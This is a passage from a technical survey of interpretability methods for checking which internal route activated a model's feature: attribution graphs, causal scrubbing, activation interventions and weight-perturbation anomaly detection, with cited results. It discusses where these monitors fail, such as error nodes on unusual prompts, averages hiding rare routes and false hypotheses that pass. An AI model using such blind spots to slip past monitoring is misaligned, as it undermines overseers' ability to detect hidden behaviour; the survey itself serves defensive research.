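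### Errors, pruning and inactive features

An exact sum can still be a poor explanation. Suppose a third prompt also gives the invented "known answer" feature a total of 3, with 4 from an error term and −1 from the user's question. Error terms have no incoming edges and no interpretation, so we can't trace the 4 back any further or say what it represents.

This happened on a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had activated the features behind Haiku's refusal. The transcoder probably reconstructed the prompt badly because the text was so unusual. This is a serious problem for route detection, since unusual prompts are often the ones an operator most wants to check. An operator could treat a large contribution from error nodes as a warning, but couldn't tell from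 it whether the route was unusual or only the input.

Pruning removes more of the evidence. A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. On one prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70. This score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from the remaining features rather than from errors or pruned nodes. A setting that pruned less left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87. Someone studying an internal feature would need to prune by influence on that feature, because a node that had little influence on the output might still have activated the feature.

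The graphs also omit inactive features, so, like simpler attribution methods, they don't show when a feature is active because another is inactive. The "can't answer" features are active on the Batkin prompt partly because no "known answer" feature inhibits them, but a graph of that prompt alone has no node for the missing inhibition. Lindsey and colleagues found it by comparing the prompt with the one about Jordan, and they had to guess which comparison would be useful.

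Graphs are also difficult to compare because a transcoder can split one concept, such as "say 'during'", into several narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. A program that compared graphs node by node might therefore report different routes where a person would see the same one. The researchers group related features by hand, and no automatic method they tried could produce all the groups they needed.

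Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter.

### The right answer by another mechanism

The error terms force the local replacement model to match the original on its prompt, so the match doesn't show that the two work in the same way. For instance, if a circuit returns the larger of a and b, a substitute that only copies a will match it whenever a is larger, but not if we lower a below b.

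Ameisen and colleagues tested for such differences by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. They also removed individual features and measured the effects on later ones. The graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. These tests of internal activations suggest that a feature's nearest causes in the graph are fairly reliable, but that its distant causes, which are the main reason to trace a whole circuit, are less so.

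The cross-layer design may add to the problem. On the Copenhagen prompt, the graph from separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly strengthening each other, but the cross-layer graph didn't. If these features do strengthen each other in the original model, the shorter cross-layer graph is easier to read but less accurate.

Some interventions also confirm less than they appear to. Anthropic's procedure holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on features before that layer necessarily agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues call this validation trivial and regard changes in the model's actual output as the most important test. But an output test shows only that a feature affected the answer, not what activated the feature.

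### Graphs that change at the cutoff

Li (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* that sparse features add their own instability. Li studied TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and three features score 5, 3.1 and 3, so the first two are active. If removing an earlier feature lowers the second score to 2.9, the third feature takes the second's place. The second drops from 3.1 to zero, and the third jumps from zero to 3. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts only that the second feature will fall to 2.9.

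Li tested neighbouring layers of small Pythia language models. Across five pairs of public autoencoders, removing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, features that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change in activations. In one pair, the standard graph's prediction was typically off by 0.739 times the size of the true change.

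Li's "margin graph" applies the predicted change to every feature's score and then selects the top k again. This reduced the error in that pair to 0.121. With ReLU autoencoders, whose features rise gradually from zero instead of jumping, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. Anthropic's transcoders give each feature its own threshold, so their features can jump too, but Li didn't measure transcoders of that type.

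Better predictions of the features did not lead to better predictions of the model's output. Li put the predicted activations back into the model and measured how well they predicted choices such as its preference for "is" over "are". The margin graph's average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one feature replaces another at the cutoff, the autoencoder's reconstruction changes more than the model's activations do, and a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. A difference in which features are active can therefore exaggerate the difference in what the model did.

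Features near the activation cutoff also make graphs vary between autoencoders. Li trained several autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points, then tried to rewrite the graph from one using another's features. This recovered 85% of the graph (measured by squared size) when the second graph kept all its features, but only 47% when it kept just the active ones. Restoring the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff closed 73% of that gap. Comparisons of routes should therefore use the same autoencoder throughout and give little weight to features that barely passed the cutoff.

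### Tracing ordinary neurons

A researcher can avoid the substitute by tracing the model's own neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neuron circuits could be as small as those made of autoencoder features, although many researchers had assumed they would require too many neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP layer's combined output instead of the individual neurons' activations, which made the circuits about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues also used RelP, a method related to layer-wise relevance propagation that freezes the non-linear steps and needs only one backward pass.

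One study tested whether the language model Llama 3.1 8B chose verbs that agreed with their subjects. Keeping about 200 neurons active and setting every other neuron to its average value preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Setting those 200 to their average values instead removed nearly all of it. In a separate test, keeping 10% of the candidate connections preserved over 80% of the preference.

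Arora and colleagues also repeated one of Anthropic's best-known cases, in which Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Haiku goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but also uses a more direct route. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, they traced 257 neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the group for the word "state" did not alter the model's top answer.

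These results are about the final output, although RelP also scores the edges between neurons and could start from an internal neuron. Neuron graphs have no error nodes, which removes one major gap, but they still freeze attention. A neuron with several meanings can also make two different routes look the same.

### Classifiers that read the graph

Reading graphs by hand is slow, so researchers have trained classifiers to evaluate them. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) built a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and tried to predict from it whether the step was correct. They replaced the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and summarised each graph with statistics such as the number of active features, their average activation and how densely they were connected. They then trained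 a standard classifier on these statistics, using steps labelled correct or incorrect. The table shows its AUROC for each combination of training and test task.

| Test task | Trained on logic | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on word problems | Trained on all three | Best method without graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false logic | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Arithmetic | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
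| Word problems | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The classifier beat every other method when trained and tested on the same task, but it transferred poorly to other tasks. A classifier trained on logic did worse than chance on word problems. Training on all three tasks helped, but that doesn't show the classifier would work on a fourth.

Even where the classifier did better, it would raise many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 95% of the wrong steps, it also flagged 37% of correct steps in arithmetic and about 79% in logic. In logic, 0.2% of the steps were wrong, so in 100,000 steps the classifier would catch 190 of the 200 errors and raise about 79,000 false alarms.

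*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used graphs to judge answers that a model bases on retrieved documents. Correct answers tended to have longer paths and contributions spread over more tokens, while wrong answers depended more on a few dominant ones. A neural network trained on these graphs judged answers more accurately than the model did when asked whether its own answer was right. The improvement averaged 11.53% over three sets of questions. Guo and colleagues trained and tested a separate network on each set, so this result is little evidence of how well a network trained on one set would work on another.

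The labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" record only whether another language model judged the answer correct. If a model ignored the documents and answered correctly from memory, the label would still be "faithful". The detector would then learn to accept answers that came from memory, which it should flag.

Zhao's classifier has the same limitation. A step counts as correct even if the model reached it for the wrong reason, and the usual computation may produce a wrong step on a hard problem. The statistics also leave out which features were involved, so two routes through different features could have nearly the same statistics. One of the statistics is the probability that the model gave to its output, which isn't a property of the route.

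A classifier can still direct a person to the right part of a graph. On the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model multiplied 7 by 14 too early. Zhao's classifier flagged the step, partly because a late-layer feature associated with multiplication was unusually active. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added first and reached the correct answer, 147, which is evidence that the feature caused the mistake. To find out why the feature was active too early, they would have had to trace its incoming edges.

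### Grouping answers by meaning and mechanism

Researchers can use clustering to look for different routes without labelling answers as right or wrong. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, sample many answers to one prompt and describe each with two lists of numbers. The first represents the answer's meaning, and the second records how much each transcoder feature on the prompt contributed, on average, to the words of the answer. Two answers can be similar in meaning but different in mechanism, or the reverse.

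The method chooses clusters that minimise

L = H + βₑDₑ + βₐDₐ

Dₑ measures how much the meanings differ within clusters, and Dₐ does the same for the contributions. H, the entropy of the cluster sizes, penalises dividing the answers too finely. The two β's set how much each kind of difference matters. The user doesn't have to fix the number of clusters in advance, but still decides how finely to divide the routes, because raising the β's produces more clusters.

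Cho and colleagues tested their clustering method on Qwen3-8B, using 300 ambiguous questions and 500 sampled answers to each. They compared it with k-means on meaning alone and on contributions alone, at similar levels of entropy. Their method had the lowest combined difference in meaning and contributions within clusters in 94% of settings. This result is modest because the method is designed partly to minimise that combined difference, while each k-means comparison used only one of the two measures.

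Rare routes are at a disadvantage here too. Each answer is weighted by its estimated probability, and assigning it to a cluster adds a penalty of −log p, where p is the cluster's share of the total weight. The penalty is 0.7 for a cluster with half the weight and 4.6 for one with 1%, so an unusual answer will join a large cluster unless it fits the small one much better.

The clusters describe routes to the final output. To study an internal feature, one could collect prompts that activate it and measure contributions to that feature instead of to the answer. Prompts with similar meanings but very different contributions would be worth examining more closely.

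## How do interventions and causal scrubbing test whether a route was used?

Attribution scores and graphs estimate what activated a feature. Researchers can test such an estimate with an intervention, in which they change something inside the network, let the later parts recompute, and measure the effect on the feature. Most published experiments measure the effect on the network's final output instead, but the same operations work for an internal feature.

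### Ablation, activation patching and path patching

Ablation removes a unit's activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces the activation with the unit's value on another input. Path patching makes this replacement along only one of the unit's outgoing connections, so the rest of the network still receives the original value.

Ablation can show that a feature needed a particular unit. The horse feature from earlier adds up a shape unit and a watermark unit. On the car with a watermark, the feature falls from 2 to 0 if we zero the watermark unit, but stays at 2 if we zero the shape unit instead. Patching can show that a unit's value is enough to activate the feature. Both units are at 0 on a picture of an empty road, and if we copy in the watermark unit's value from the car, the feature rises to 2. These results apply only to these inputs and replacement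 values, so something else may activate the feature on other pictures.

Path patching can separate some routes that activation patching can't. In the three-number circuit, which outputs 1 if the larger of a and b equals the larger of b and c, the number b feeds both maxima. The table shows what happens if we patch in b = 50 from another input.

| Input (a, b, c) | b = 50 in both maxima | b = 50 in the first maximum only |
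|---|---|---|
| (31, 60, 12), typical route | 50 and 50, output 1 | 50 and 60, output 0 |
| (60, 12, 60), rare route | 60 and 60, output 1 | 60 and 60, output 1 |

On the typical route, the maxima match because both receive the same b, so changing b in only one of them breaks the match. On the rare route, the first maximum comes from a, and the change has no effect.

These experiments test a simple description of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the underlying theory of when a readable algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network's details.

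### Which value to put in

The result of an ablation depends on the replacement value. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects to using either zeros or averages as replacements. Suppose a unit is at 4 on half of all inputs and at 10 on the other half. It is never at 0 or at its average of 7, so either replacement gives later layers a value they never received in training. If the output then changes, the cause may be the unfamiliar value rather than the loss of information.

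Redwood prefers resampling, which replaces the unit's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input. The replacement is realistic but carries no information about the current input. If the output stays about the same across many such replacements, the later layers probably didn't depend on what the unit had detected.

### Causal scrubbing, step by step

Causal scrubbing applies resampling to a complete explanation of a network's behaviour. It has six steps:

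1. Describe the network as a graph of computations that leads from the input to the output.
2. Write the hypothesis as a smaller graph. Each node corresponds to one part of the network and specifies what that part computes. Any part with no counterpart is irrelevant under the hypothesis.
3. Pick a reference input at random from the dataset.
4. Work backwards from the output. For each relevant part, pick a random input on which the part should have the same value as on the reference input. Compute the part's activation from that input, after treating the parts that feed it in the same way.
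5. For each irrelevant part, use its activation on any random input. All irrelevant parts that feed the same node share one random input.
6. Measure the error of the resulting output. Repeat for many reference inputs, and compare the average error with that of the original network.

In Redwood's example, a network receives three numbers. Under the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D checks whether either answer is yes. On the input (5, 6, 7), we can replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since the first number is above 3 in both. Part C has no role in the hypothesis, so we can replace its activation with its activation on any input. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be about as accurate after these replacements as before.

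The usual score is the share of performance recovered:

recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original)

Each L is an average loss, a measure of error. L_original is the loss of the unaltered network, L_scrubbed is the loss after scrubbing, and L_random is the loss when the network's answers are shuffled among the inputs. A score of 100% means that scrubbing did not increase the average loss, and 0% means that the network scrubbed according to the hypothesis did no better than the shuffled answers.

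### Tests on brackets and repeated text

Redwood first tested a tiny transformer that classifies sequences of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A sequence is balanced if it has as many opening as closing brackets and every closing bracket comes after the opening bracket it matches. The hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the counts are equal and that the first bracket is an opening one, while a third head checks the nesting.

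This description of the three heads recovered 93% of performance. An earlier version, without the check on the first bracket, recovered 88%. That average was fairly good, but it didn't show that the earlier version was wrong about sequences such as "))((", which the heads treat differently from other sequences with equal counts.

Recovery fell as the hypothesis became more specific. It was 88% when Redwood added claims about where the first two heads get their information, 84% when it added claims about the third head instead, and 72% when it added both. The 72% figure overstates how well the scrubbed model performed. Its loss was 1.22, while a model that ignored the brackets and always predicted the overall frequency of balanced sequences would have had a loss of only 0.573.

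The other test was about induction, in which a language model continues a phrase by copying what followed it earlier. For example, a model that has read "Mr. Dursley" can complete "Mrs. Durs" with "ley". Certain attention heads do much of this copying. Each head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token it can read. The match between query and key determines where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies. On the standard account, the query and the value come directly from the tokens, while the key comes from an earlier head that records at each position which token preceded it.

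*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested this account on a model with two attention layers, scrubbing the three parts separately and then together. Performance is scaled so that 0% is the level when the induction heads read an unrelated text and 100% is the original level.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
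| Adds other first-layer heads, using attention unrelated to the text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves several first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replaces some of those heads with a simpler description | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

Testing only the value would have made the standard account look nearly right. The researchers preferred the last hypothesis to the one that recovered 91% because it makes more specific claims and therefore allows more replacements. A hypothesis that allows very few replacements can easily get a high score.

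Both tests measured the final output. To test routes to an internal feature, an experimenter would treat that feature's activation as the output and scrub only what comes before it.

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote in a review of *Causal Scrubbing* that its core contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to leave the field a few months later. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a network that isn't a toy. Someone replying to the review reported that hypotheses about small models trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

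### A 99% average that hides the rare route

We can scrub the three-number circuit under the hypothesis that it outputs 1 only when b is the largest number, counting ties. The simplest version treats the whole circuit as one part. We replace the reference input with a random input that matches it on whether b is the largest.

When b is the largest, the output is always 1, so no replacement changes it. Among the other inputs, the share with an output of 1, which we call q, is about 0.0075, as we saw earlier.

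A rare-route input such as (60, 12, 60) keeps its output of 1 only if the replacement also takes the rare route, which has probability q. An input with output 0 keeps that output with probability 1 − q.

| Reference inputs | Number | Output survives |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1, b is the largest | 338,350 | 100% |
| Output 1, rare route | 4,950 | 0.7% |
| Output 0 | 656,700 | 99.3% |
| All inputs | 1,000,000 | 99.0% |

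Scoring each input separately makes the rare route obvious, while averaging hides it. Every typical activation survives all its replacements, but a rare one has less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving three in a row. The average over all inputs is 99.0%, which would look like excellent support for the hypothesis. Restricting it to inputs with output 1 lowers it only to 98.6%.

This suggests a way to detect atypical routes. We would find a hypothesis that explains a feature's activations on the trusted set, scrub each new input many times, and flag the inputs on which the activation rarely persists. This proposal extrapolates from the worked example. Redwood designed causal scrubbing to explain average behaviour over a dataset, and the published tests don't measure how well it flags individual inputs.

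This test would be harder to apply to a real network. In this example, no typical activation of the circuit fails the test, but explanations that recover only 72% to 91% of a network's performance must fail on many ordinary inputs, and each failure could become a false alarm. The pool of replacement inputs also has to include ordinary inputs that don't activate the feature. If we drew replacements only from trusted activations of the circuit, b would be the largest number in all of them, and we would have no replacement for (60, 12, 60).

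A good trial would use a behaviour with two plausible causes. ARC has suggested several such behaviours for language models. For instance, a model may write that a character screams because it represents the character as scared or because it represents them as excited.

### False hypotheses that pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes tests on small programs whose workings the experimenters knew. One program adds four digits in a fixed order. The experimenters used causal scrubbing to test a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders, and the loss rose with the number of steps the hypothesis got wrong. The correct order had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for random labels.

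The same experimenters found false hypotheses with perfect scores. In one case, the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The program outputs the first bit, so it is wrong on half of all inputs. The false hypothesis says it outputs the second bit, so scrubbing keeps the second bit and replaces the first at random. The program is then wrong half the time on every input. The average error is 0.5 both before and after scrubbing, so the false hypothesis scores 100%.

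The experimenters call this "cancellation" and expect it to be more common when a model performs badly. They recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs, where the changes no longer cancel. They report that researchers at Redwood had started doing this. Comparing the scrubbed output with the original output, as we did for the circuit, also avoids the problem.

Scores for individual inputs don't help identify the route if the hypothesis is correct but too general. ARC's proposed test had the same problem. The hypothesis "this part sorts a list" passes whichever sorting algorithm the part uses, and "the two maxima are equal" passes on every input to the three-number circuit, including those that take the rare route.

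Redwood lists further weaknesses. The method can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the dataset, as truth and obedience did in the earlier probe example. Replacements also require exactly equal values, which is a problem for continuous quantities such as brightness. A network may also use a rule of thumb along with a second circuit that suppresses the rule when it doesn't apply. A hypothesis that omits the second circuit can then make the rule seem to explain more than it does. Redwood proposes letting an adversary add whatever detail to the hypothesis would change its score most.

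### Activations with two sufficient causes

A feature may have more than one cause on the same input, each strong enough to activate it alone. Suppose

f = max(u₁, u₂), with u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 1.9.

| Units left on | f |
|---|---|
| Both | 2 |
| u₁ only | 2 |
| u₂ only | 1.9 |
| Neither | 0 |

A slight increase in u₁ raises f by the same amount, while a slight increase in u₂ has no effect. Gradient times activation therefore attributes all of f to u₁. But removing u₁ lowers f by only 0.1, and removing u₂ doesn't lower it at all. We would conclude from the gradient that u₁ is the cause, and from the single removals that neither unit matters much. We have to remove both to find that together they account for the whole activation.

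One way to divide the credit is to remove the units in every possible order and average the drops in f for each unit. Removing u₁ first lowers f by 0.1, and removing it second lowers f by 2, for an average of 1.05. The average for u₂ is 0.95. These averages are called Shapley values and come from game theory. They give credit to both causes but require many more measurements, because 20 candidate units have over a million combinations.

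Even after dividing the credit, an operator doesn't know whether to trust the activation. If u₁ detects a horse's shape and u₂ detects a watermark, the input is probably a horse with a watermark, and "which route activated the feature?" has no single answer. A more useful question is whether the intended cause would have been enough on its own. Here the horse's shape is enough, since f stays at 2 with the watermark unit off. On the car with a watermark, turning that unit off would reduce f to 0.

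### Backups that take over

In the last example, both causes were active before the intervention, but networks can also compensate afterward. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* describes how later components make up for part of what an ablation removes, even when it removes only a single attention head. This repair is also noisy.

Self-repair comes partly from the way language models rescale their activations between layers, roughly by dividing them by their overall size. Suppose the activations are (3, 4). Their size is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the next layer receives (0.6, 0.8). If we set the first number to 0, the size falls to 4 and the next layer receives (0, 1). The second number now has a larger effect, although we didn't change it. The study attributes perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling.

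Some of the rest comes from neurons that normally erase what earlier components have written. If an experimenter removes the earlier contribution, there is less to erase. Only a few neurons do this on any one prompt, but they differ between prompts, so an experimenter can't find the backups once and correct for them everywhere.

A small effect after an ablation has at least three possible explanations: the unit was not a cause, another active cause was sufficient, or a later part of the network compensated for the loss. If the experimenter holds the other units at their original values while removing one, those units cannot compensate. The ablation then measures only the removed unit's direct effect, so the experimenter has to test its indirect effects separately.

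### Unnatural internal states

Interventions can also put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Resampling keeps each replaced activation realistic, but their combination may not be realistic. In the bracket experiment, testing the most detailed hypothesis meant combining activations from up to 51 sequences in a single run. If two units are equal on every real input, resampling just one of them makes them differ.

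It may seem safer to avoid interventions and study only the activations that occur naturally. However, Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved that observed activations and outputs generally don't determine what an intervention would do. Suppose again that u₁ and u₂ are equal on every recorded input. The records then fit all three of these formulas equally well:

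| Formula | f when both units are 2 | f after setting u₂ to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| f = u₁ | 2 | 2 |
| f = u₂ | 2 | 0 |
| f = 2u₁ − u₂ | 2 | 4 |

The records don't even show whether removing u₂ would raise or lower f. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the units never vary separately. Methods that use only recorded values, such as clustering and probes, share this limit. A researcher with access to the weights can compute the gradient or perform the intervention.

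Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence on sparse features in versions of GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, measuring effects on the model's final answer. When removing a feature changed the answer's probability, the gradient had predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe fitted to recorded activations. In an example they picked after their main analysis, Gemma gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature that an association-based method ranked first barely changed that probability, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%.

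They also found that their typical edit lay almost entirely outside the directions in which the recorded activations varied. This is partly because each comparison used at most 11 prompts, whose activations can vary in at most 10 independent directions out of thousands. A larger sample would cover more. Even so, the result is a reason to be careful with large edits, since a network may respond to an unfamiliar state in ways it never does to real inputs.

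### Different computations on different inputs

A hypothesis may fail because the network computes one thing on some inputs and something else on others. Researchers can look for this by checking which inputs can exchange activations. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a test on language models that judge how two sentences relate logically. The researchers drew a graph of 1,000 examples and linked each pair for which patching in both directions had the effect the hypothesis predicted. They looked for the largest set in which all examples were linked to each other. The hypothesis made no wrong predictions within that set, but a single failed exchange with any member was enough to exclude an example.

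*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) relaxed this rule by allowing several hypotheses at once. The researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. One hypothesis was that the network first adds the first two numbers. To test this, they could run it on 1 + 2 + 3, replace the activations that should hold the sum of the first two numbers with those from a run on 4 + 5 + 6, and check whether the answer became 9 + 3 = 12. Other hypotheses were that the network first adds a different pair, or that it still holds the numbers separately.

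In the middle layers, no hypothesis with intermediate steps worked on every input. Pîslar and colleagues therefore divided the inputs among the hypotheses:

1. For each hypothesis, test patches between all pairs of inputs.
2. Rank the inputs by how often their patches work, and add them to a group in that order for as long as the group's average accuracy stays above a chosen threshold.
3. Keep the largest group that any hypothesis produces, remove its inputs and repeat with the rest.

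The researchers assigned inputs that fit no other hypothesis to a trivial one, under which the network computes the answer in a single step. This hypothesis is always accurate but explains nothing, so they also measured how many inputs they could assign to the other hypotheses.

The best reported result came from a second task, in which the network evaluated 64 logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". When perfect accuracy was required, a pair of hypotheses covered 88% of the expressions, while each alone covered less than 50%. Some improvement is built in, because the procedure starts with the best single hypothesis and can only add inputs. The researchers also chose the groups using the same patches that measured their accuracy, so the result doesn't show how well the grouping would work on new inputs.

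This method comes closest of those in this section to sorting inputs by route, although it judges every patch by the final output. Someone could apply it to a feature by measuring the feature's activation after each patch instead. The inputs left over for the trivial hypothesis would then be the suspicious ones. But two groups of inputs wouldn't necessarily have different routes. The network may do the same addition on both and be further along on one of them by the layer in question, which is how the researchers describe some of the differences.

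### What activated a feature and what it does next

Suppressing a feature, as with the "known answer" features, shows what the feature affects but not what activated it. To find the cause, the experimenter has to change something earlier in the network and measure the feature's activation.

A feature can be active on a prompt without affecting the answer. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features in one of Anthropic's models that respond to the word "green" and to contexts about green. Both are active when someone asks for the colour of grass, but suppressing feature B changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing feature A does not change it. Feature A mainly connects to later features for hexadecimal colour codes, which web pages use to specify colours. When someone asks for the hex value of green, suppressing feature A changes the answer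 from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

Both green features activated correctly on the question about grass. The experiment shows only that one of them affected the answer, not whether they activated by similar routes. To compare their routes, someone would have to intervene on the earlier features that respond to "grass" and "color", and then measure both green features.

Goel and colleagues also tested whether connections to later features help predict a feature's effect. They collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the model's answer when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only the texts that most strongly activate each feature, 0.381 when the later features were added,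 and 0.355 when the words that each feature directly promotes were added as well. Even the best of these scores is closer to chance than to perfect, and the researchers present the work as preliminary.

One feature can have very different effects in different contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* removed the same feature across many prompts in Gemma 2 2B and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. The changes rarely followed a single pattern. They were more orderly for features that carry facts, such as which country a city is in, but even these features usually had several patterns of effect. For features involved in copying or following a rule from the prompt, the changes were mostly scattered.

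A feature can affect different words on different prompts even if only one route activates it. In one of the study's prompts, a string of random words appears twice, and the model has to repeat the word that followed it the first time. A feature that helps with this might activate for the same reason every time, because the string has occurred before. But removing the feature would lower the score of "enlarged" on one prompt and of some other word on the next, because the word to copy is different.

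## Can changes to the model's weights show which inputs share a route?

The experiments in the last section changed a network's activations. Researchers can also change the weights slightly and run many inputs through the altered network. If two inputs depend on the same weights, a change that makes the network worse at one will often make it worse at the other. This method measures whether inputs share weights, one of the three criteria for sharing a route, without researchers having to identify the important weights or explain what they do.

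### Four small changes to the weights

The usual measurement is the loss on each input. If the network gives an answer probability p, the loss is −log p, so a probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1. In this invented example, an experimenter nudges all the weights at random four times and records three losses after each nudge.

| Nudge | Trusted input | Test input A | Test input B |
|---|---|---|---|
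| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Correlation with trusted input | | 1 | 0 |

The loss on A is always twice the trusted loss, so the correlation is 1. The trusted losses differ from their average by −0.01, 0.03, −0.03 and 0.01, and the losses on B differ from theirs by 0.01, −0.01, −0.01 and 0.01. The products of these pairs sum to 0, so the correlation for B is 0 and a detector would flag it. The average losses on A and B are similar, 0.22 and 0.20, so comparing them would not have distinguished A from B.

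Four nudges are far too few in practice. Even if two losses varied independently and were normally distributed, their correlation across four nudges would be above 0.5 a quarter of the time.

### Influence functions

The method grew out of attempts to work out which training examples are responsible for something a model does. An influence function estimates how a quantity φ, such as the loss on a test input, would change if training gave one example z slightly more weight. The classical formula is

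influence of z on φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) gives how fast the loss on z changes with each weight, and ∇φ gives how fast φ changes with each weight. The Hessian, H, describes how the total training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse converts the extra emphasis on z into a change in the trained weights.

A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. The Hessian also has no inverse if some change to the weights leaves the training loss the same. For instance, the network's outputs stay the same if we double every weight going into a ReLU neuron, double its constant and halve the weights coming out.

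Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse by measuring a covariance over many nearby settings of the weights, w:

influence of z on φ = −Cov(ℓ(z; w), φ(w))

The minus sign is there because extra training on z lowers the loss on z. If φ rises and falls with that loss, φ should fall too.

The nudges are only partly random. A program starts from the trained weights and repeatedly makes a small change that lowers the loss on a few examples, pulls the weights back towards their trained values, and adds noise. The weights therefore move through settings at which the model still works. A user has to choose how strongly to pull them back and how much extra loss to tolerate, and Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous theory for making these choices. Sampling a neural network's weights this way can also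 be biased.

In the language model Pythia 2.8B, Kreer and colleagues found strong correlations between "She" and the French "elle", and between "3" and "three". These pairs share a meaning but not a spelling, so the correlations reflect more than matching text.

### Addition and division in one network

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) tested whether correlated losses could separate two tasks that one network had learned. They trained a two-layer transformer to add and divide modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. They then computed the loss kernel, a table of the covariance between the losses on each pair of inputs, for 10,000 problems split equally between the tasks.

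Covariances between an addition problem and a division problem were close to zero, while those within each task were substantially larger. A plot that placed strongly correlated problems close together had a separate cluster for each task. A single axis, fitted to how the losses responded to the nudges, separated the tasks with an AUROC of 0.931. A small third cluster contained problems that divide zero by another number. The answer is always 0, so the network may have learned a simpler way to solve them, but the identical answers might also explain the cluster.

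This test was easier than most cases of route detection because each task had its own vocabulary, so anyone could have separated the problems by reading them. Adam and colleagues also didn't know enough about the network's internals to say whether it used separate weights for the two tasks.

Adam and colleagues proved that the covariance is zero if the tasks depend on entirely separate weights. But a covariance of zero doesn't prove that the weights are separate. Suppose nudges change two weights by independent random amounts, a and b, of the same typical size. If one input's loss changes by a + b and another's by a − b, the covariance is zero, although both losses depend on both weights. Adam and colleagues describe the kernel as a tool for finding correlations to investigate, not for establishing causes.

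### Comparing a new input with trusted ones

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, researchers at the University of Melbourne use these correlations to flag suspicious outputs. Their method has five steps:

1. Split the trusted inputs into a sampling set, which guides the nudges, and a reference set.
2. Record the model's own answer to each reference input and each test input.
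3. Nudge the weights many times, and record the loss for each of those answers after every nudge.
4. Correlate the losses on each test input with those on every reference input.
5. Combine the correlations into one score, and flag test inputs with low scores.

The simplest score is the average correlation:

score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of Corr(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w))

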